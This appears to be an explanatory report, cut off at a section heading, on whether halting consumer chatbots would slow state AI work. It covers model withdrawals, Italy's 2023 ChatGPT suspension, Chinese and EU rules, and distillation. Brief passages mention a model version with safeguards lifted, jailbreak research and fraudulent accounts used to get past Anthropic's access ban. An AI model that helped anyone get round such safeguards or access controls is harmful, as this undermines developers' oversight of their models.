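# Whether halting consumer chatbots would stop government AI development

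## What stops and what continues when a chatbot is halted

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI service for the general public. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. Since 2023, regulators have ordered developers to withdraw chatbots, the Pentagon has tried to exclude one developer from government purchasing, and developers have voluntarily held back models. Over the same period, governments began regularly using these companies' technology, and some state laboratories started training their own models.

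If a government or developer closes only a public chatbot app, very little state AI work stops. State AI work means AI that a government buys, adapts, builds or tests for its own use, including military and intelligence use. An order against the underlying model can stop much more. In June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

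Halting a chatbot can mean pausing training, withholding a release, or withdrawing a service already in use, and these affect different parts of the system.

### The layers of an AI service

It helps to take a chatbot apart from the top down.

- The app is the website or phone program into which a member of the public types a question.
- The programming interface, or API, is a paid connection through which the software of firms and agencies sends questions to a model directly, with no app in between.
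- The model is the trained system that produces the answers. One model can sit behind several products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 is the version with certain safeguards lifted, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.
- The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds them, and has suitable hardware, can run the model without the developer.
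- The training run is the long computation that produces the weights.
- Computing power is the stock of chips on which both training and everyday use depend.

A ban on a consumer chatbot app would stop people from using the app, but firms and agencies that pay for the programming interface would keep their access. The developer would also keep the model's weights, and the ban would not prevent it from training its next model on the same chips.

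Weights matter most for governments because they can be moved. The files may run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Van der Weij quotes this account from an April 2026 Vox report in a post on the forum LessWrong. Shutting down the public website after such a delivery would have no technical effect on the laboratory's copy.

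Law can also act on the lower layers. The directive of June 2026 covered Anthropic's two models by name, so companies had to look for them in API calls, internal tools and automated agents as well as in user logins. National Law Review calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable at its date). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that went a layer further down, controlling exports of the chips that training requires as well as certain closed-weight models. Two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The effect of a "chatbot ban" on state users therefore depends mostly on which layers the order covers.

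### How governments get their AI

The easiest way for an agency to get AI is to buy a commercial service. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, added ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work in August 2026, after months of security testing. The portal already offered Google's Gemini. Sandia National Laboratories, another of the American weapons laboratories, set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of just buying a corporate licence. Its staff can put sensitive but unclassified questions to it, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Both arrangements would probably survive a ban on the public app, which they don't depend on, but fail under an order against the model, because they need somebody outside the government to keep hosting it.

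Officials who use the public chatbot are more exposed, because they would lose access as soon as it was halted. OpenAI said in January 2025 that workers at 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent ChatGPT more than 18 million messages since 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The article does not separate public accounts from government contracts, so it is unclear how many of those messages closing the app would have prevented.

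A tailored copy on a classified network is much further from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced models that only people in classified environments can use. The company said these models refuse less often when given classified material and read intelligence and defence documents better, and that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. How far OpenAI has adjusted models for the military is disputed. The Intercept (2026) reported on a contract document with the phrase "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer then said the document was not the final version, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

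At Los Alamos, the government also owns the computer. The laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, to a classified network in 2025 and runs o3 on it for researchers at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described this as the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT tomorrow, nothing technical would stop o3 from running on Venado. The laboratory would miss out on the next model, however, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation to get anything newer than the 2025 model it has. Computing power is also a limit, since Venado's move to the classified network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been running on it, according to the Vox report that van der Weij quotes.

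State laboratories can also build a model from scratch. The three weapons laboratories did so in 2025 with a prototype called Chandler, described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). Each laboratory holds data that it cannot easily share with the other two, so they used federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays in several places. In each round, every laboratory trains the model on its own data and sends out only its updated weights. Software averages the three sets into a single model and returns it to the laboratories for the next round. The project's lead, Siva Rajamanickam, said they undertook the effort because commercial language models often fall short on the laboratories' questions, since the relevant data never leaves the laboratories.

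Chandler needed no public chatbot at any stage, but it did need private companies. The software that coordinated the training, NVFlare, comes from Nvidia, and the software that ran it at each site, Torchtitan, comes from Meta. Both are open-source, so the laboratories can keep using the versions they have. The chips come from Nvidia and AMD. Chandler shows that state laboratories can train a language model on their own machines, but not that they can match a frontier model. The evidence on quality is weaker because Sandia's article gives neither the model's size nor any test score, and a laboratory newsletter is unlikely to report shortcomings.

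China's armed forces have long relied on similar state developers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. "AI-related" covers far more than language models, and the data end just before the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025.

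The remaining way to get AI is to adapt weights that a developer, such as DeepSeek, has published for anyone to download. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems this way. Dozens of Chinese military procurement documents over six months of 2025 called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, saw a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of those that Jamestown had seen. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also cites requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek. Tenders don't prove that the buyers got working systems, but the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and Chinese defence firms had already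 adapted both foreign and domestic models into specialised ones.

OpenAI has also published open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article reporting that US defence users see in these models a chance of AI that works offline and that they can customise. Of all the ways to get AI, running an open-weight model depends least on the public service. A developer can close its app, delete the download page and decline to publish its next model, but every copy already on a military server will still run.

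### Withdrawal, compelled sale, divestiture and exclusion

News reports tend to describe quite different legal acts as a government "cracking down" on an AI company. These acts affect state users differently, and two of them have opposite effects.

| Legal act | What the government demands | The public service | Supply to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw | The developer takes down a service or a model | Closes, wholly or in part | Depends on the layers that the order names |
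| Compelled sale | The developer supplies a product to the government | Stays open | Continues or grows, whatever the developer prefers |
| Forced divestiture | The owner sells a business or product, or leaves the market | Gets a new owner, or closes | No direct change |
| Exclusion from purchasing | Agencies, and sometimes their contractors, stop buying from a supplier | Stays open | Shrinks or ends |

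The United States usually compels sales through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. The best-known forced divestiture concerns TikTok, a video app. People cite it as a precedent for AI because it shows that a legislature can make a foreign owner choose between selling a consumer product and leaving the market.

Exclusion and withdrawal are easy to confuse because Anthropic faced both within a few months. Early in 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicated that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, as ExecutiveGov (2026) reported. That designation excludes a supplier from defence or federal purchasing on security grounds. It targeted the government's own use of Claude and did not affect the public app. The June directive, by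 contrast, closed two models to everyone, including the public. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) covers both acts and reports that an appeals court refused to pause the earlier designation, while another judge blocked a wider ban on government use.

### How a public halt could still reach the state

Even where an order covers only the public service, the effects could travel to state users by five routes.

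Subscriptions from the public help pay for training the models that government agencies later buy, so a long halt could leave a developer with less to spend on the next model. But a halt would also free the chips that had been answering the public's questions, and the company could use them for government customers or for training. Whether a halt helps or harms government AI work therefore depends partly on how the company uses those chips and whether it can still afford them.

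Staff are a third route. When OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado, it also promised that researchers with security clearances would review uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget. Employees can also delay a deployment. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its workforce would accept military use of ChatGPT before it joined GenAI.mil. A halt that divided a company's staff, or sent them to other employers, could affect its government work even if no contract changed.

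User data are another connection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company required Fable 5 customers to let it retain their data for a time so that it could study jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards). A service with no users yields no such data, so a government that relies on the same safeguards would lose some of the benefit of this research. This looks like the weakest of the five connections for models that agencies run on classified networks, where the users and their questions are different.

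The last route is shared access, in which state users get a model through a programme that also serves private organisations. The NSA's red teams, who attack their own agency's systems to find flaws, had authority to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. They lost access in June 2026, according to a US official cited by Defense One. The NSA's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An agency that relies on shared access has no other supply unless it arranged one beforehand.

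### Four questions for each case

Determining whether a halt slowed state AI work requires asking the same questions of every case. Did a regulator, a ministry, a court or the developer itself impose the halt? Which layers, users and territory did it cover? What did state users keep, whether through an exemption, a separate contract or a copy of the weights? And what did those users do next?

Documents usually answer the first two questions. It is harder to establish what government users kept, because agencies seldom discuss their tools. The reports of the NSA's losses rest on anonymous sources, one of whom told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. After a halt, an agency may wait for the service to return, move to another supplier, run an older copy or start building its own. The time it loses in doing so is the best available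 measure of how much the halt slowed its work.

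## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later. OpenAI kept its model and weights throughout, and programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The case is good evidence of what people do when a public chatbot disappears, but much weaker evidence about state AI work.

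### The order and the return of the service

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority temporarily or permanently restrict or ban a company's processing of such data. The Garante could therefore act against a chatbot under privacy law before the EU had any powers specific to AI models.

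On 20 March ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante opened an urgent investigation. It found that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models, according to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023). It also found that some of what ChatGPT produced about people was inaccurate, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

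The order limited the processing of data about people in Italy and did not mention closing a website. But a chatbot can hardly answer someone's question without processing what that person types, so OpenAI blocked the whole country. The block was poorly suited to the complaint about training, because OpenAI had already trained the model and keeping people in Italy off the site removed nothing from it.

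Talks moved quickly. OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, which appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). By 30 April the company had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users in Italy before they signed up or returned;
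- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they had an account;
- let them have false information about themselves corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for stricter age checks by 31 May. Several of these obligations concerned training, but none required OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, stop training the next one or change what it supplied to governments. The Garante lifted the ban in late April.

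### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued until November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court's judgment in OpenAI's challenge, lists the grounds. The Garante accused the company of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, of training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and of gaps in its privacy policy and age checks. It also said OpenAI had not carried out the media campaign required by its April 2023 order.

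In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the fining order altogether.

The court struck down the fine on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where that establishment is. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its proceedings for a fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, but the court ruled that it should have passed the file to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) describes the ruling as based almost entirely on this procedural point,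 so it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law in 2023. OpenAI's lawsuit was against the fine, and the court did not strike down the earlier suspension.

The ruling makes it harder for Italy to act alone against a developer with an Irish subsidiary. Each national authority can still act separately against a developer with no establishment in the EU. In January 2025 the Garante used the same urgent power against the Chinese company DeepSeek, ordering it to limit its processing of Italian users' data.

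Such an order works quickly only if the company cooperates. OpenAI cooperated and did the blocking itself. If a foreign company ignored the order, its website would stay open until Italy got internet providers to block it, and people who had already installed the app might keep using it. An order against DeepSeek's chatbot also does not affect the copies of its published weights that others already run.

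### What happened to programmers' output

The ban came without warning and applied in Italy but not in neighbouring countries, which made it a natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used it to study 36,358 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban (27 to 30 March) and four after it (3 to 6 April).

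Their method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in Italy after the ban and subtracts the change in the other countries over the same days. What remains is the estimated effect of the ban, if Italian users would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. The equation is:

Y_it = βD_it + α_i + λ_t + γ_dow + σ_d × t + ε_it

For most measures, Y_it is 1 if user i did a given kind of work on day t and 0 if not. D_it is 1 for Italian users after the ban, and β is the ban's effect. α_i accounts for each user's usual level of activity, λ_t for daily changes that affected everyone, and γ_dow for the pattern of the working week. σ_d × t allows Italy and the comparison group to follow different straight-line trends, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder.

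The table gives β in percentage points, with the average for each group in brackets. "Output" means a user did at least one productive thing, such as adding code, on a given day. An "issue" is a reported bug or task. The last column measures how far project owners accepted the changes a user proposed.

| Group | Output | Issues closed | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | +0.6 (23.1) | −0.5 (1.4) | +0.5 (3.6) |
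| Less experienced (account from 2017 or later) | +1.9 (23.4) | −0.2 (0.9) | +1.2 (2.6) |
| Experienced (account from before 2017) | −0.8 (22.9) | −0.8 (2.0) | −0.3 (4.7) |

Overall output did not measurably fall. The estimate for all users is slightly positive, and its 95% confidence interval includes a drop of at most about one percentage point, from an average of 23%. The clearest loss was in closing issues, which became about a third less likely.

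Less experienced users seem to have done better without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these users down, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The gain peaked two days after the ban took effect and then shrank.

These results are less firm than the sample size suggests. When the researchers drop the straight-line trends from the equation in an appendix, the overall fall in closed issues nearly disappears, and the overall rise in output becomes statistically significant. Four days on either side of the ban is little data for estimating a trend. The researchers also ran a placebo test, treating the ban as if it had started a week early. Acceptance of Italian users' changes dipped relative to the other countries in that week,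 so part of the later improvement may be a rebound. The researchers did not find a large fall in output across all users in either check.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found what they call suggestive evidence of harm to experienced programmers. Among the 11,938 users they could compare within the same projects, experienced Italians became about a fifth less likely to produce output on a given project and day.

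In an earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported a much larger drop. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France, using a sample of 8,193 users, 1,786 of them in Italy. They measured output by "releases", finished versions of software that others can install. Releases are rare, and the chance that a user would publish one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%.

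That drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. The effect on releases was also gone over the following three business days. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure should not be used as the estimate of the ban's effect. At most, it supports a disruption of about two days to one kind of work.

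Both versions probably understate how losing ChatGPT affected the people who relied on it. GitHub's records don't show who used the chatbot, so the averages include many programmers who didn't. Some users could switch to Copilot, and others got around the block.

### Getting round the block

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, as does Tor, a free network that hides the origin of traffic by passing it through several computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined daily Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users in 25 EU countries. They used data from the other countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the ban, then compared that estimate with the actual figures.

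On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 percentage points above that estimate. They averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. These points measure relative interest in a topic, not its share of all searches. Use of Tor bridges, entry points to the network that are not publicly listed and so are harder for firewalls to identify, was about 9% above the estimate over the week. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

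The searches show that people wanted a way round the block, but the researchers had no daily figures on actual VPN use, so they couldn't tell how many people found one. The rise in bridge users is better evidence of changed behaviour, although Tor has many other uses. Searches fell back within days, perhaps because people had found a way round the block or because they had lost interest.

People could easily get round this block at home. It was harder at work because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A halt in one country is therefore likely to be more effective in offices than in homes, and even more so in a government department that strictly controls its computers.

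### Italian officials and state research

The order did not distinguish between private citizens and public employees, so officials who used the public site would have lost access too. The GitHub study does not show how much that mattered, because its data mix code from companies, volunteers and research organisations, and the researchers could not separate the types of project. The study also followed programmers, whereas much of what a ministry might do with a chatbot is drafting and summarising.

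Even good data on Italian ministries would not settle whether halting consumer chatbots would stop government AI development. Italy was not building frontier models in 2023, so the ban had no leading state programme to slow. The developer was American, and the Garante's order could not restrict its training runs or its dealings with the American government. A comparable order in the United States would apply to a company in its home market, where its largest government customers are.

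The suspension lasted only four weeks and affected only Italian users, so it could hardly have cost OpenAI much subscription income or led it to move many chips and staff to other work. It therefore doesn't test these slower effects of a halt.

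## Chinese and European rules that cover public chatbots and exempt military work

China issued rules for generative AI a few months after the Garante's order against ChatGPT, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Both let a regulator withdraw a chatbot from public use and exempt military work. The exemptions work differently, which matters to a ministry that rents its model from a company ordered to withdraw its chatbot.

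### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

Seven Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that offers such a service through an API also counts as a provider, so closing the app would not free it from the rules. Providers must:

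- "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism;
- take responsibility for what the service generates, as the producers of that content;
- stop and remove illegal content when they find it, correct the model by further training, and report the matter to the authorities;
- use training data and underlying models that come from lawful sources;
- carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

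Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The Measures do not provide for orders to delete weights or stop a training run.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public. The list doesn't mention ministries or the PLA, but their internal systems also fall outside the Measures, which cover only services offered to the public. The Measures therefore don't require a military institute that trains a model for its own network to register it, filter its answers or check where its data came from.

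The exemption covers less of the work of a company that already runs a public chatbot. Such a company must use lawful data in pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, so ByteDance and Alibaba cannot treat all their development work as private research.

The regulators did not want to slow development. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more lenient toward immature services, with more emphasis on encouraging innovation, than the draft the CAC published in April. Article 6 promotes Chinese work on algorithms, chips and software, as well as shared platforms for training data. The rules therefore restrict AI services offered to the public while promising support for the technology underneath.

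### The 2026 rules on human-like services

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a second set of rules, aimed at AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide "sustained emotional interaction" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless these involve that kind of interaction.

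Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind all users to watch the time. They must also carry out a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that internal use and research would probably fall outside these rules too, because neither is an offer to the public.

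The fines are tiny for companies of this size, starting at 10,000 yuan and reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) only where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The greater threat is the power in Article 30 to order a provider to stop the service (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

The largest companies acted before the deadline. Tencent removed user-built characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the app's agent feature would close on 15 July. These agents were chatbot characters with a fixed personality and tone, such as a tutor or a companion, which users could design. On 4 July, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions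 on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen had about 166 million.

Why they went this far is not entirely clear. Chen reports that Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", whereas Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. The second explanation fits the text of the rules better. They allow companion services for adults, subject to assessments and safeguards, but largely leave providers to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, so removing the characters was a safe choice.

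The withdrawal was also narrow. The general assistants kept running, as did smaller companies' companion apps, and Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, which Just Security identifies as ByteDance's own Maoxiang. Hundreds of millions of people used the affected apps, but the companies kept the underlying models in service and withdrew nothing that a ministry would need for drafting, translation or analysis.

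One of the rules could affect the models, because it bars providers from training on sensitive personal information from these conversations without the user's separate consent. Providers will therefore have somewhat less data from the public, but this probably matters little for military or administrative models, which need different data.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act applies to products on the EU market, a wider category than services to the public because it includes models sold only to other businesses. That breadth is one reason the Act needs an explicit military exemption and China's Measures do not.

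The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the general-purpose model inside it. Three parts of Article 2 matter for state users. All three remain after the EU's July 2026 changes, as shown in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | Member states' powers over national security, and AI systems in so far as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
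| Article 2(6) | AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions |

The military exemption depends on how a system is used, not on whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The European Commission summarises it as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, which is narrower than the law. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that the Act does not cover a civilian system when an army uses it for defence, but still applies to civilian use of the same system.

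Police work gets no such exemption. A system that serves both an intelligence agency and a police force must comply with the Act when the police use it, but the intelligence agency's use stays exempt.

### The power to recall a model

*Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

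Under Article 101, a provider that does not comply with the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot in Europe, and a member state's defence ministry uses the same model to sort intelligence reports. The Commission finds a serious risk and requests a recall. The company closes the chatbot in the EU and cuts off its business customers. Whether the ministry can keep using the model depends on how it gets access.

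**The ministry holds the weights.** The Act defines recalling an AI *system* as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, but does not define recalling a *model*. If the same meaning carries over, the company might have to ask the ministry to return or delete its copy. The ministry could refuse, because the Act must not affect national security powers "in any event", and the company could not switch off a copy on an isolated network. The ministry would keep the current model but might lose support and updates.

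The case is harder if the company hosts the model. The ministry's use is exempt, and Recital 24 supports its freedom to continue. But Article 2(3) exempts military *systems* and does not mention models, while Article 93 is aimed at the model itself, which the company has also sold to the public. The reading that favours the ministry looks stronger, since the protection of national security powers is not limited to systems. Under that reading, the Commission could not forbid the supply, but the company would not have to continue it. A company facing a large fine might shut down every copy it hosts until the law was clearer. The ministry would then need a contract that guaranteed service, or another supplier.

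A ministry employee who drafts job advertisements in the public app would lose access like everyone else. Writing job advertisements is unlikely to count as an exclusively military purpose, and even if it did, the service would no longer be available.

The company would not have to stop developing its next model in any of these situations, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. It could also still supply the American military after a recall limited to the EU.

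In China, an order under the Interim Measures to suspend a public chatbot would not cover a separate contract with the PLA, because that contract is not a service to the public.

### The dispute over the exemptions

Supporters of the European exemption argue mainly that the Union had little authority to regulate national security, because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military use, particularly for lethal force. A practical argument is that a civilian regulator could not inspect a classified system without access to secrets, and that a power to switch the system off during a conflict would make the regulator a target for foreign pressure.

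Critics' first objection is that the military exemption's boundaries are unclear. The Commission's original proposal exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, called for an amendment to clarify what that covered. The final text instead extended the exemption to defence and national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is hard to separate from public security, which remains within the Act, and that this creates legal uncertainty. A system that monitors a protest movement could plausibly count as either, which gives a government a reason to describe police work as national security.

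A broader complaint, that the exemptions leave the most dangerous uses unregulated, is correct about these particular laws but goes too far as a claim about law in general. A Chinese companion app must interrupt an adult user after two hours, while neither the Chinese nor the European rules place a comparable duty on a model that helps an officer choose targets. But armed forces must still follow the laws of war, and Verfassungsblog notes that other applicable law may limit the European exception. Those laws can make a use illegal, but they don't give a civilian regulator a power similar to the Commission's power to recall the model.

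### Access cut off from outside

The best-known American chatbots have also been officially unavailable in China for years. China's internet filter blocks ChatGPT, and Article 20 of the Interim Measures provides for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. American companies have withheld their services too. OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to users in mainland China, and in June 2024 it told developers there that it would block their use of its API from 9 July.

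In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned from using its models, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance China's military. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from avoiding its geographic ban through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore.

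These closures are more relevant to state AI work than Italy's four-week suspension because they have lasted and because China has a large military AI programme. They are still an imperfect test. The PLA would hardly have put classified material into a chatbot on American servers even if OpenAI had allowed it, so the closures probably had little effect on its secret work, though they could have affected universities and defence companies more.

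### What Chinese military users run instead

Chinese military researchers had found a substitute before OpenAI closed its API. A team that included researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science adapted Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had published, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They described it in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that on a downloaded copy. The paper is good evidence that the researchers built a tool, but it does not show that soldiers used it. The training set was small, at about 100,000 military dialogue records.

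After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, interest moved to Chinese weights. The evidence is of uneven quality:

- **Tenders.** The military tenders from 2025 that the Jamestown Foundation collected are good evidence of demand for DeepSeek-based tools, but not of delivery.
- **Company announcements.** In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. A manufacturer's publicity is weak evidence of how well the vehicle works or whether the army has bought it.
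- **Official allegations.** In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official counted more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the claims independently.

Public records could also understate the use, because the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive purchases. The documents support only the conclusion that by 2025 Chinese military buyers wanted tools based on open models and some institutes were building them without any service from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is unknown how much better the tools would have been, or how much sooner they would have been ready, with access to American services.

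### Training on the answers of American models

The closures might have slowed Chinese state work indirectly, through the companies that build the models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer needs an account to use the stronger model, but not access to its weights.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so if the allegation is right, its geographic ban did not keep out developers willing to disguise their accounts.

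Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so outsiders have reason to want the underlying records. Even if the accusations are accurate, they do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copied answers. Anthropic also warned that distilled models could end up in military and surveillance systems, but it did not trace any copied answers to such a system.

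Closing the public app and the API worldwide would block distillation more effectively than banning Chinese customers, because no accounts would be left to disguise. Developers could still use the answers they had already collected.

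## The TikTok law and forced sales of consumer software

The US government has also tried to keep a foreign-owned service open under a new owner. In April 2024, when the Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which led to the app's sale. The law is the closest American precedent for forcing the sale of a chatbot, but most chatbots fit its definitions poorly.

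### What the law requires

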